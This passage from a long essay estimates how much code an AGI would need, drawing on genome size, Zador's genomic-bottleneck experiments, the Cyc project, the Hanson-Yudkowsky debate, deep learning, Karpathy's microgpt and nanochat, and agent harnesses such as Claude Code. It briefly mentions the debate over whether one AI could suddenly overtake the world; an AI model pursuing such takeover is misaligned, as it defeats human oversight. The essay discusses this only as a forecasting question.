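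But people can't predict encrypted text either, and an AGI only has to do intellectual work about as well as people do. Legg's theorem is about learning every sequence up to some complexity, which an AGI doesn't need to do, so it does little to support the Linux commenter's argument. A more relevant theory would limit the computing time of both the world and the predictor, and would measure how quickly the predictor learns. Legg suggests something like this and expects it to be much harder to analyse.

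### What the genome can hold

People are general intelligences that grow from a known quantity of inherited instructions. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes

Everyone has two copies of the genome, but they are so similar that the second adds little information. So the genome can contribute at most about 775 megabytes to a newborn brain.

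The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used this argument in 2010 to estimate how much code it would take to simulate a brain. The biologist PZ Myers quotes and attacks the calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Kurzweil started with about 800 million bytes and reckoned that removing repetition would reduce them to 50 million. He assigned half of that to the brain, which left 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

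That is 25 bytes per line. At the same rate, the whole uncompressed genome would be 31 million lines, almost as many as the Linux kernel has without comments and blank lines. The upper limit by itself therefore doesn't rule out a codebase about that long. A tighter limit depends on how much of the genome we can leave out.

We can surely leave out a lot of the genome, because it also has to build the liver and the immune system. *Lost in translation* calls it implausible that every position in the genome has a function and matters to the brain. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, say that DNA is hugely redundant and that most of our 20,000 or so genes probably carry no information specific to brains. But they also say we can't know how much information comes from non-coding DNA, which makes up most of the genome. If a tenth of the genome mattered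 and half of that concerned the brain, the brain's share would be 39 megabytes, or about 1.6 million lines of code. Those two fractions are only illustrative, as, in effect, is Kurzweil's half.

### Whether genome size measures design effort

With the organic constants from COCOMO, a million lines would take about 280 person-years, a large project but one that a medium-sized company could afford. Myers thinks such figures are meaningless because the genome doesn't contain the design of the brain. In his view the genome is the data, and the program is the development of the organism, in which billions of cells interact with each other and with their surroundings. Kurzweil would have to simulate all of that to get a brain from the genome. His example is RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids. Biologists had to find out by experiment how it works with other proteins because they couldn't deduce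 this from its sequence.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. He was using information theory to answer people who thought that a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that the two men agree that reverse-engineering the brain requires studying the brain itself.

In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) argued that the size of a seed puts no upper bound on the complexity of what grows from it, because later interactions keep adding information. He says you can't infer from the number of transistors in an Intel processor that Microsoft Word must be small.

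This is only partly right, as Kolmogorov complexity helps to show. Running a program can't produce output more complex than the program and its inputs together, however intricate the run. So if development only unfolded the genome according to the laws of chemistry, the newborn brain would be no more complex than the genome plus a description of the egg and those laws. Microsoft Word isn't a counterexample, because programmers wrote it and put it into the computer from outside.

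Chance and experience do shape the brain as it develops. Myers notes that every pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, is unique, and that the genome doesn't specify the differences. These differences matter a great deal for copying a particular person's brain, but less for AGI. Identical twins have differently wired brains and both can think, so intelligence can't depend on one exact set of random details.

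Myers's argument is much stronger on effort. The genome is a short program only for a machine made of living cells. To run it on a computer, somebody would have to add the chemistry, whose length is the constant we usually ignore when changing from one computer to another. The basic laws may not take many lines, but simulating an embryo from them would take far too much computation. Engineers would need shortcuts, and to find those they would have to understand what the genome does. So Kurzweil's million lines may be a fair guess at how much code would be enough, but the estimate of 280 person-years is worth very little, because COCOMO assumes that the programmers know what to write.

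### From a small genome to a large brain

The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) considers a brain of 10¹¹ neurons with about a thousand connections each. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a list of all 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections could inherit a complete wiring list, but humans can only inherit rules for wiring. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck.

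The rules can be very short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders hunt as soon as they are born, and young mice raised by another species still dig burrows like those of their own species. He therefore doesn't conclude that the genome holds little more than a clever learning algorithm. If he is right, much of the brain's share of the genome could encode innate skills that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. The small size of that share would then mean that the instructions are compact, but not necessarily simple.

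In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), Zador and his colleagues later tested whether a small set of rules can produce a large working network. They used two neural networks, a large one to do a task and a small one to act as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a label. Given the labels of two neurons, the small network outputs the weight of the connection between them. They trained the large network for a while, trained the small one to imitate its weights, and then used the small one to generate a new large network. In the experiment on handwritten digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times.

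For that task, the small network had 1,973 parameters and generated 636,010, a 322-fold compression. The generated network recognised 94 percent of the digits with no further training, compared with about 98 percent for an ordinary trained network. On small colour photographs, a network compressed 92-fold classified 76 percent correctly, compared with 89 percent after full training. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well as the original.

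These networks started with more skill, but in the photograph experiment they didn't learn any faster. A network generated from the rules for digits was also slightly slower than a random one at learning to recognise clothing. Transfer from the photographs to pictures of house numbers worked much better, and did as well as copying all the weights. So compact rules can encode useful skills, and some of those skills are general. But the highest compression ratio in these experiments is still well over a hundred times smaller than the one Zador calculates for the brain.

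A newer paper, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026), examines how the rules grow with the task. The researchers built networks from identical modules of 20 to 80 neurons. The networks had to remember up to 40 recent bits and compute, for example, whether they contained an odd number of ones. When the researchers trained the connections between modules directly, the number of trained parameters grew in proportion to the length of the memory and the square of the module size. When a small network generated those connections, the number of trained parameters stayed nearly constant as the memory grew longer. This is consistent with the idea that a few rules can wire a large brain, though remembering 40 bits is a toy problem.

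### Learning rules and what they learn

Lillicrap and Kording describe the same contrast in artificial systems. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and the learning rules of such systems fit in a few pages. But in 2019, researchers couldn't readily compress the weights of networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters. Nobody could read the compressed versions as rules.

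Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that most of the information in the weights comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary facts. Adults know, for example, that balloons are rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them. Nobody is born knowing this, and it cannot be derived from a simple principle. People can recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and they seem to know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. The two researchers therefore expect a system with human abilities to be very hard to compress, however short its learning rules are. This is a conjecture about brains, but if it is right, the program for an educated adult would be long even though the program for the learner is short.

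A LessWrong user asked how large the source code is compared with what the system learns, in machines and in people. The user reasoned that if AGI could fit in a 500-line program, it would come from a few insights and might arrive suddenly, but if it took gigabytes of source code, progress would come in small pieces.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who in 2025 described how a small group might build AGI, answered that programmers' hours matter more than bits, because making a network much larger takes hardly any more programming. He accepted the genome as an upper limit, but a very loose one, because so much of it deals with other tasks, such as making proteins and controlling chemical concentrations.

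Byrnes thinks that the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, runs a single learning algorithm throughout, a theory many people reject. On that theory, a programmer who already knew the algorithm would mainly need a table of the innate connections between regions and another of settings for each region, such as when it should stop learning. He guessed, with very low confidence, that the two tables would take a few kilobytes. That estimate covers only part of an AGI, because it leaves out the algorithm itself and the rest of the brain, which has jobs such as marking human speech as worth attention. He also expected that giving an AGI goals its makers would approve of could take a lot of extra work.

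### What the small numbers leave out

Another contributor to that discussion objected that education also supplies information, so we should count the culture as well as the brain. This is true of the finished mind. A newborn can't do any intellectual work, and an adult who had grown up without language or teaching could do very little. Children also learn through their bodies, by dropping things and seeing what happens. The 775 megabytes are thus a limit on the size of the learner, and an AGI would also need some substitute for a child's upbringing.

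The substitute for upbringing could be data instead of code. Carmack assumed that his short program would have plenty of data, and much of human culture is already available as text. The need for a substitute would make the codebase longer only if programmers had to enter the knowledge by hand, which Robin Hanson expected and Eliezer Yudkowsky did not.

John Tooby, one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, had a more basic objection. He argues in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015) that any program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others, so there can't be a master algorithm for general intelligence. In his view, evolution built minds by bundling many specialised programs, for things like faces, contagion and the motion of objects, and the bundle needs extra machinery to translate between programs and decide which of them to trust. For example, when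 Tooby was halfway up a cliff, one program made him want to freeze and another made him want to get to safety.

Part of this is supported by the no-free-lunch theorem, which Zador mentions and by which every learning method does badly on some kind of data. But as with Legg's contrary sequence, such data may never come up. The genome also limits Tooby's bundle of inherited programs, which must all fit in 775 megabytes. That still leaves room for a million lines of specialised code, more than a small group could write by hand in a reasonable time.

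The strong form of Tooby's law looks less plausible than it did in 2015, because a single training procedure now produces language models that can write French, contracts and computer programs. Even if each model contains many specialised programs, as Tooby could reply, no programmer had to write them.

### Writing the program and finding it

If the short program exists and is 500 lines long, the COCOMO estimate for writing it is a little over one person-month, which doesn't include the time needed to find the idea.

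The number of possible programs gives some sense of the difference. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. For 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, there are 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates. A computer that tested a billion every second would need 40 trillion years to try them all, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A t-shirt with 500 characters holds 4,000 bits, which allows about 10¹²⁰⁴ possible programs. The number of possibilities has 1.2 million digits for 20,000 lines at Kurzweil's 25 bytes each, and 60 million digits for his million lines.

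Nobody searches like this. Researchers start from methods that already do something, change them and keep what helps. Most of those strings are also gibberish, and presumably a great many different programs would work. So the huge numbers show only that a program's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to find, not that the search is hopeless.

Training has an advantage over programming because the computer can calculate how to improve every weight. A small change to source code usually breaks it or does nothing, and there is no formula for which changes would improve it. Evolution had no such formula either. It found the human genome by trial and error over hundreds of millions of years, with what Zador calls "countless quadrillions" of individuals. People can search much more intelligently, and they can study the brain that evolution produced, but the history of the genome suggests that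 25 megabytes could still take a lot of work to write.

Mathematical proof may not be able to replace the experiments. Legg proved a second theorem about his predictors, which says that for any consistent set of axioms, there is a level of complexity beyond which nobody can prove that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even when it does. He estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits, and concludes that developing very general predictors must become mainly experimental. His predictors are more general than an AGI has to be, so the theorem doesn't rule out finding AGI by pure thought. In practice, though, people test a learning algorithm by training something with it, so a lone programmer with the right 500 lines would still have to pay for the training.

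## Hand-written knowledge or learning from data

A child can start with a small set of inherited instructions because it learns the rest from the world. If a program couldn't do the same, somebody would have to write down everything it needed to know. This is a much better argument for a very large codebase than the commenter's example of Linux. If common sense consists of millions of facts and rules, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and people must enter them by hand, then an AGI needs a codebase of millions of lines before it can do anything useful.

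### Why Lenat wanted a million rules

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 on this theory. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) explains the theory with sentences that a machine might have to read. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. If we replace "feared" with "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both, so a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are.

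Books rarely state such knowledge, because writers assume that readers already have it. Lenat saw a circular problem here. A program has to understand text to learn common sense from it, but it needs common sense to understand the text. He thought machine learning had the same difficulty, since people and programs learn at the edge of what they already know. He proposed to "prime the pump" by having people write about a million rules by hand. From the mid-1990s, the program would have enough knowledge to read and learn the rest. He and his colleague Mary Shepherd thought they had little chance of success, but they saw no alternative.

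### How Cyc reasoned

By 1995, Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written rules and facts, which its makers called assertions. They wrote these in an extended form of predicate logic, a formal language for statements about things and the relations between them. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives an example of the system in use. It spotted a possible case of insider dealing after an organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier. In ordinary logical notation, which differs from Cyc's own, the rule it used is

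∀*x* ∀*y* (SatNextTo(*x*, *y*) → Know(*x*, *y*))

or "for any two people, if they sat next to each other, they know each other". The chart supplies a fact about two employees, *A* and *B*:

SatNextTo(*A*, *B*)

The inference engine, the part of the program that combines assertions, puts *A* and *B* in place of *x* and *y* and concludes

Know(*A*, *B*)

It can then use this conclusion in further steps, and a person can inspect the whole chain.

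The rule fails for strangers on a train, and nearly every common-sense rule has exceptions. Lenat's example is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. Cyc therefore treated most assertions as true by default and put each one in a context with stated assumptions, such as that there is enough light to see. When assertions conflicted, Cyc compared the arguments for and against a conclusion.

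At first, each assertion also had a number for how certain it was. This became unmanageable because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, sometimes adjusting the last few decimal places so that one rule would slightly outweigh another. The staff replaced most of the numbers with statements that one assertion is less likely than another. They also had to abandon their original language, which was awkward for expressing what people believe or want. Both changes suggest that building a large store of knowledge takes design as well as data entry.

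The number of rules depends on that design too. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. One general assertion, that two occupations are more or less unrelated unless one is a special case of the other, made about a million assertions like "Surgeons are rarely masons" unnecessary. Lenat called the exact count a red herring for this reason. His estimates of how many rules were needed still help test the theory. Cyc went well past both the million that he thought would let it start learning and the ten million that the 2009 commenter attributed to him.

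### What Cyc cost and what came of it

Liu writes in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, that it produced 30 million rules over 40 years, using 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. That is an average of 50 people and $5 million a year, or about $7 per rule. By 1995, the project had used about 100 person-years to write its first million rules. Total effort had grown 20-fold by Liu's count, and the number of rules 30-fold. If the two counts cover the same kind of rule, which is uncertain, the average effort per rule fell by about a third.

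So a medium-sized company could write even a very large store of knowledge by hand. But this knowledge didn't produce the learning that was supposed to follow. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes a passage from Liu's essay which says that Lenat predicted the system would go on to read ordinary text and conduct scientific experiments by itself, and that he repeatedly expected a breakthrough that never came. Cyc did have some commercial uses, such as helping doctors search for patients who met a complicated description. Liu finds no evidence that it had general intelligence, and says that the company's secrecy and insularity made matters worse. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) also suggests that Cyc had little influence on other AI research partly because it was a closed system.

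### Content and architecture

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, defended Cyc in 2008 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts and a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. They mainly argued about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson suspected that the answer depended on how much of a mind is architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, and how much is content, meaning its many small modular ones. He compared a mind to New York, where the layout of the roads and subways matters less than the many people doing specific things.

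In a post called "I Heart Cyc", Hanson agreed with Lenat that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. Lenat had drawn this lesson from EURISKO, his earlier program that could modify its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky admired EURISKO but thought Lenat had been wasting his life since, so Hanson told him to take Lenat's lesson seriously. Hanson expected developers to settle on common standards and share their work, so that many organisations would build up the content together. He thought loners who start from scratch rarely beat such groups. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture.

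Yudkowsky answered that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random string and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well, but Cyc's rule about seating would become something like "if *x* G0417 *y*, then *x* G2208 *y*", and nothing in the program would connect either string with offices or acquaintances. Hanson replied that a person who had to speak and hear random strings couldn't hold a conversation either. That is true, but the person could still recognise an office on walking into one, because people know offices through more than words, and Cyc had no information beyond the strings.

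Yudkowsky saw intelligence as the ability to learn many things rather than the knowledge of them. He thought it was mostly a matter of architecture, which in turn was mostly a matter of deep insights. In 2011 he guessed that about ten of these insights were still missing. He was sure the number was not one or a thousand, and thought it was probably not a hundred. He admitted that this was an intuition, formed by looking through an encyclopaedia of cognitive science and a book on probabilistic reasoning and judging how much was still unexplained. He thought a small group of programmers could teach the resulting system at first, and that it would learn the rest from electronic data.

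His best evidence came from chimpanzees. Their brains have almost the same areas as ours, and he argued that the five million years since the two lines separated were too short for evolution to add much complex machinery. Yet chimpanzees do no science, so it seems a modest change to the architecture can matter more than anything a chimpanzee could learn. Hanson thought the change had worked through content, because language let people accumulate what others had discovered. I think both could be right, since a small change to the learner may make a vast store of learned content possible.

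Hanson also argued that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a million-fold (2²⁰), far less than he thought one AI would need to overtake the world. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover, but it is much less relevant to the size of a first AGI, which only has to match people.

The two came closest to agreeing when Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby learns from raw data. Hanson said it does, but it also inherits a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and its parents direct its attention and tell it things. He counted all of this as content, not just facts like the capital of France. Yudkowsky said this was much like how he pictured an AI, except that the AI would start with substantially less built-in information. They still disagreed about quantities that neither could measure.

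Yudkowsky also said that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from how large a group it takes to find them. Hanson's example on group size was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the first computer mouse and a working hypertext system in 1968. Engelbart understood very early what computers could do, but Hanson thought that most tools also need thousands of small insights, usually from a large community of builders and users. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed, but other people developed the ideas.

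### Yudkowsky's earlier position

Six years before the debate, Yudkowsky had criticized the search for a simple secret of intelligence. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) calls intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" and blames AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope that one discovery, like a law of physics, would explain everything. Researchers kept choosing a single feature of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, and expecting the rest to follow from it.

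In the paper, Yudkowsky describes the mind as a system of specialised parts that depend on each other. A body stops working if you remove the heart, and he thought that many parts of the mind were similarly essential. In his view, a first AI could be primitive compared with a person and still need "a tremendous amount of functional complexity". This seems closer to the Linux commenter's position than to asciilifeform's.

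Yudkowsky kept part of this view. In the 2011 debate he still described the mind as several major systems working together, and ten insights are a lot of theory if each takes a book to explain. But he now emphasized how few ideas were missing rather than how much there was to design. He didn't estimate lines of code in either case, and ten insights could lead to a program of five thousand lines or five million.

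### What the failures show

If AGI may take both an insight and a large project, the failure of very large projects is only weak evidence for asciilifeform's t-shirt claim, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose that AGI takes only an insight, only a large project, or both, and that we start by giving each possibility a probability of one third. A large project that lacks the insight is certain to fail in the two cases where AGI takes an insight. If AGI takes only a large project, suppose that the project still had a 50 percent chance of failing, through bad management or a poor choice of design. After it fails, the probability that AGI takes only an insight is

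1 / (1 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.4

The probability that it takes both is also 0.4, and the probability that it takes only a large project falls to 0.2. Ten such failures would make the last possibility very unlikely, but the other two would remain equally likely, so we can't learn from the failures whether the insight alone would be enough.

Small projects had failed too. As Yudkowsky told it in 2002, the field's history was largely a series of projects that each tried one idea and then gave it up. If AGI takes only one short idea, each of these projects had some chance of success, so their failure is evidence against that view. The evidence is weak because there are so many possible ideas to try.

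Cyc was also smaller than the word "pyramid" suggests. Its 2,000 person-years are a quarter of Wheeler's estimate for Red Hat Linux 7.1, and in 2008 Hanson thought it had only a small fraction of our common sense. Hanson also listed several choices that people had criticised, such as its logic-like language and its focus on answering questions instead of acting. Any of these could have made the project fail even if Lenat was right about content. The failure is much stronger evidence against Lenat's prediction that learning would take off at around a million rules, since it hadn't at 30 million.

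### What deep learning settled

The best-known argument against hand-written knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of the subject. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building in researchers' knowledge helped for a while, but search or learning on faster computers later did better. He thought the contents of minds were so complex that researchers should stop trying to write them down and should instead build only methods that can discover them.

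Language models have since solved Lenat's circular problem. A network that predicts the next word starts with no understanding, but it can improve slightly with each example, so it doesn't need a million rules to begin. Text also contains more common sense than Lenat acknowledged. Authors rarely state that people must be awake to eat, but the people they describe eating are almost always awake, and a network that sees enough text can presumably learn the pattern.

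The content turned out to be vast, as Lenat and Hanson had said, but it is now in the weights and training data, and programmers didn't have to enter it by hand. If hand entry had been the only way and AGI had needed a hundred times as many rules as Cyc, the job would have taken 200,000 person-years and $20 billion at Cyc's rates. Funders could easily have stopped such a project. Instead, developers could start with text that people had already written for other reasons.

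Hanson was therefore right about how much content an AI would need, and language models do inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage," as he said an AI would have to. He was wrong to expect people to code so much of it by hand. The "pure fantasy" came fairly close to happening, although human writing is hardly raw data. In 2011 Hanson also observed that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously, and Sutton made a similar point eight years later.

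Yudkowsky was right that Cyc was a dead end and that the ability to learn mattered more than a stock of facts. But he expected the learner to come from a deep understanding of intelligence, and to need little data and computing power. In a 2008 post he said he was "emphatically not" using neural networks, and listed ways people fool themselves into thinking they can build AI without understanding it. The list includes Cyc's method, and also raising venture capital for a supercomputer to run the best available neural networks, which is roughly what the leading companies later did. In 2002 he had called neural networks generically intelligent but not generally intelligent, and thought they could at most support the early stages of a more elaborate design.

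Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson gave up his main position. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for the importance of architecture, since centuries of human knowledge about Go had proved unnecessary. Hanson didn't think one board game was strong evidence about general intelligence. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2023, Yudkowsky said that the language model GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had expected this technology to become. Hanson wrote in a post that month, *AI Risk, Again*, that he still thought it unlikely that one AI would suddenly outgrow all the others.

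Lenat didn't accept that learning had made Cyc obsolete. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue that language models produce answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct. In reply to their questions, ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. They want a trustworthy general AI to combine a language model with explicit knowledge and an inference engine, so that anyone can check each reasoning step and its source. They admit that reasoning becomes much too slow if the logical language can express anything we can say in English, though they say Cyc has ways around this.

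Mistakes from 2023 are weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026. But the argument is about whether people can trust and check an AI's answers, and a system could do nearly all intellectual work while its reasoning remained hard to check. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus doesn't expect anyone to use Cyc as a ready-made replacement for language models, but he thinks somebody still has to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it. If he is right, an AGI might need a large store of explicit rules as well as its weights. But people might not have to write many of them, because a language model can draft rules from ordinary text. Lenat had hoped Cyc would start doing this in the mid-1990s.

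## How much code today's AI systems contain

Because a language model keeps its knowledge in its weights, the program that trains it can be very short. Karpathy's *microgpt*, from February 2026, trains a tiny network of the same type as ChatGPT's in 200 lines of Python, with no outside libraries. Karpathy says he can't simplify the program any further, and that everything else in a large language model "is just efficiency".

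### What the 200 lines do

The training data are about 32,000 first names. The program represents each letter as a numbered token and uses one more token to mark the beginning and end of a name, for a total of 27 tokens. At every position in a name, the network predicts the next token from the ones before it.

Each token starts as a list of 16 numbers. In a step called attention, the network calculates three more lists from it: a query, a key and a value. Karpathy describes the query as what the token is looking for, the key as what it contains and the value as what it offers. The network compares the query *q* of the current token with the key *k*ₛ at each position *s* up to that point:

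*score*ₛ = *q* · *k*ₛ / √*d*

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and *d* is the length of the lists. The network turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, then averages the values using those shares as weights. At the second "m" in "emma", for example, the network might have learned a query that matches vowels, so the "e" counts for more. A further step processes each position separately, and the network outputs a probability for each of the 27 tokens.

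If *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next, the loss is

*L* = −log *p*

A network that gives 27 tokens equal probability has a loss of about 3.3, and one that gives the correct token a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. To find how each weight affects the loss, the program records every addition and multiplication, then works backwards through the record. Karpathy's example is *L* = *a* × *b* + *a*, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. Raising *a* by 0.001 raises *L* by 0.004, because the product rises by 0.003 and the added *a* by 0.001. Once the program has calculated how all 4,192 weights affect the loss, it adjusts each one slightly to lower the loss and goes on to the next name.

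After training on 1,000 names, which takes about a minute on a laptop, the network has a loss of about 2.37, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 11 equally likely letters. To write a new name, it picks a token according to the probabilities it has predicted, adds that token to the input and predicts again. The results include "kamon", "karai" and "anton".

### From names to a chatbot

Karpathy's nanochat project, described in *nanochat* (Willison, 2025), uses about 8,000 lines of code to train a chat model, run it and provide a web page for talking to it. Karpathy suggests renting a machine with eight GPUs for about $24 an hour. Four hours of training, or about $100, produce a model with 561 million weights that can hold a simple conversation. Twelve hours produce one slightly better than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. When Willison asked a copy of the model about dogs, it falsely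 answered that it was a vet who had worked with over 1,000 of them.

Nanochat is shorter than Carmack's "tens of thousands of lines", but it is not AGI. According to Karpathy, the differences between microgpt and a production model don't change the core algorithm. Production models have hundreds of billions of weights, use tokens that stand for whole words or pieces of words, and arrange the parts of the network somewhat differently. They first learn to continue documents, then train on curated conversations, and then train on their own answers, which people, other models or programs have scored.

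But "just efficiency" understates how much efficiency matters. In its minute of training, microgpt processes about 7,000 tokens. At the same speed per weight and token, a model with 100 billion weights would need about 65 billion years to train on 10 trillion tokens, nearly five times the age of the universe. Most of the extra code in a real training system is there to finish the calculation in months.

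### What large-scale training adds

The first addition is a library that does the arithmetic on GPUs. Nanochat uses PyTorch, which can calculate with millions of numbers at once and automatically works out the effect of each weight. *Source lines of code*, an undated comparison from PyTorch's smaller rival OpenNN, lists 834,319 lines of C and C++ in PyTorch, or 920,576 with its GPU code. Another undated count, *pytorch / pytorch*, lists 1,190,840 lines plus 476,501 lines of tests. The larger count includes Python, about 18 percent of the total, which accounts for most of the difference.

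PyTorch is long partly because it supports so many kinds of hardware and calculation. OpenNN has only 34,926 lines of C and C++, although its makers don't claim it can do everything PyTorch can.

A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so another layer of software has to divide the weights and data among thousands of them and keep the pieces consistent. *veScale* (2025) describes one such system, built on PyTorch, with 76,000 lines of Python, 1,000 of C++ and 300 of GPU code. NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs, publishes another, called Megatron-LM. Either would take a small group a long time to write, but both are far smaller than an operating system.

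When a training run uses thousands of chips, something is nearly always broken. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, with 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused most of them. Software restarted the work so reliably that people had to step in for major repairs only three times. Without such software, a frontier developer would lose a large part of its computing time, though a group that trains for four hours on eight GPUs doesn't need it.

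Other code collects text, removes duplicates and poor material, and mixes the rest in chosen proportions. A serving system then answers many users at once. It groups their requests, stores intermediate results to avoid recalculating them, and may round the weights to save memory. Free programs such as vLLM do much of this. Frontier developers keep most of their own versions private, so outsiders can't add up the code behind a leading model.

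The number of lines also leaves out much of the work. A single number in one line may set how fast training adjusts the weights, but the best value depends on the size of the model and the data. Karpathy says that a wrong detail at full scale can waste millions of dollars of compute, so teams run many smaller experiments first. They may need months to choose a few dozen settings.

D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described a similar imbalance in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They wrote that a mature system might be at most 5 percent learning code and at least 95 percent "glue code", which connects general-purpose packages to everything else. Their examples were commercial systems that had to run reliably for years, so the paper is good evidence that an AI product needs a lot of ordinary software. It doesn't show how much software a research group needs to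 get a new learning method working.

### Code that other people wrote

Nanochat's 8,000 lines are less than one percent of the length of PyTorch, which itself depends on Python, NVIDIA's chip libraries and an operating system. This dependence is the modern form of Menezes's objection to Carmack. By COCOMO's organic constants, writing 1.19 million lines takes about 340 person-years, which would cost $46 million at Wheeler's rate. A small group that had to write all of this software first would never get to train a model.

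A group can download PyTorch in minutes, and a funder can't take back the copies people already have. Microgpt includes its own few dozen lines of code for calculating how each weight affects the model's error, so the learning algorithm needs PyTorch only for speed.

The reply is weaker over the long term. New chips need new code, and companies pay many of the people who write it. If the companies stopped paying, the free libraries would keep working on old hardware but gradually fall behind as new chips came out. NVIDIA's chip libraries cost nothing, but much of their code is secret, and they are of little use to someone who can't get NVIDIA's chips.

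Coding agents might replace some of the borrowed code. *VibeTensor* (2026) describes a deep-learning library that AI agents generated, with 63,543 lines in its core and 21,913 lines of Python tests. Its makers tested it by running training from start to finish. However, the agents had PyTorch as an example to follow, and one automatic check compares the names of the library's available functions with PyTorch's. The library also runs on NVIDIA's software. Like the port of Bun, it is evidence about whether agents can rebuild a known kind of program.

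Old code can also contain knowledge that is easy to lose in a rewrite. *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*, a programmer's blog post, describes how the internet company Cloudflare used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, in a week. Within days, people found several critical security holes in the new version, including some that Next.js's developers had already fixed in the original. The post argues that a line of code from a project with years of use is worth far more than a new one. If so, the borrowed libraries are more valuable than their replacement cost suggests, and it matters more that they are free.

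### The software around a model

A language model only produces text. To edit files or send messages, it needs a program, called a harness, that passes it information and carries out its instructions. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of the harness for its coding agent, Claude Code. The leak reportedly contained around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, and Anthropic confirmed that some internal source code had leaked (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). *SDAD* (2026) gives a more exact press figure of about 512,000 lines.

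The leak didn't include the weights, so anyone who copied the half-million lines could study how Claude Code works but would still need a model to run it with. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) reports that within days, about 100,000 people had starred a volunteer project on the code-sharing site GitHub that rebuilt the design in other programming languages.

Very little of the code in Claude Code decides what the AI does next. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an independent analysis that put this share at 1.6 percent, or about 8,000 of 512,000 lines. The rest included code for safety controls, handling tools, and selecting the information the model sees. The split depends on what the analysts counted as a decision, but it is consistent with other coding agents.

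Barbaste and colleagues examined the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them in versions from July 2026. The longest was OpenAI's Codex, at about 1.1 million lines. The shortest was Mini-SWE-Agent, a research project with about 5,000 lines in total and a core of roughly 100. The core sends the task to a model, runs the command the model writes, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model finishes or reaches a limit on cost or steps.

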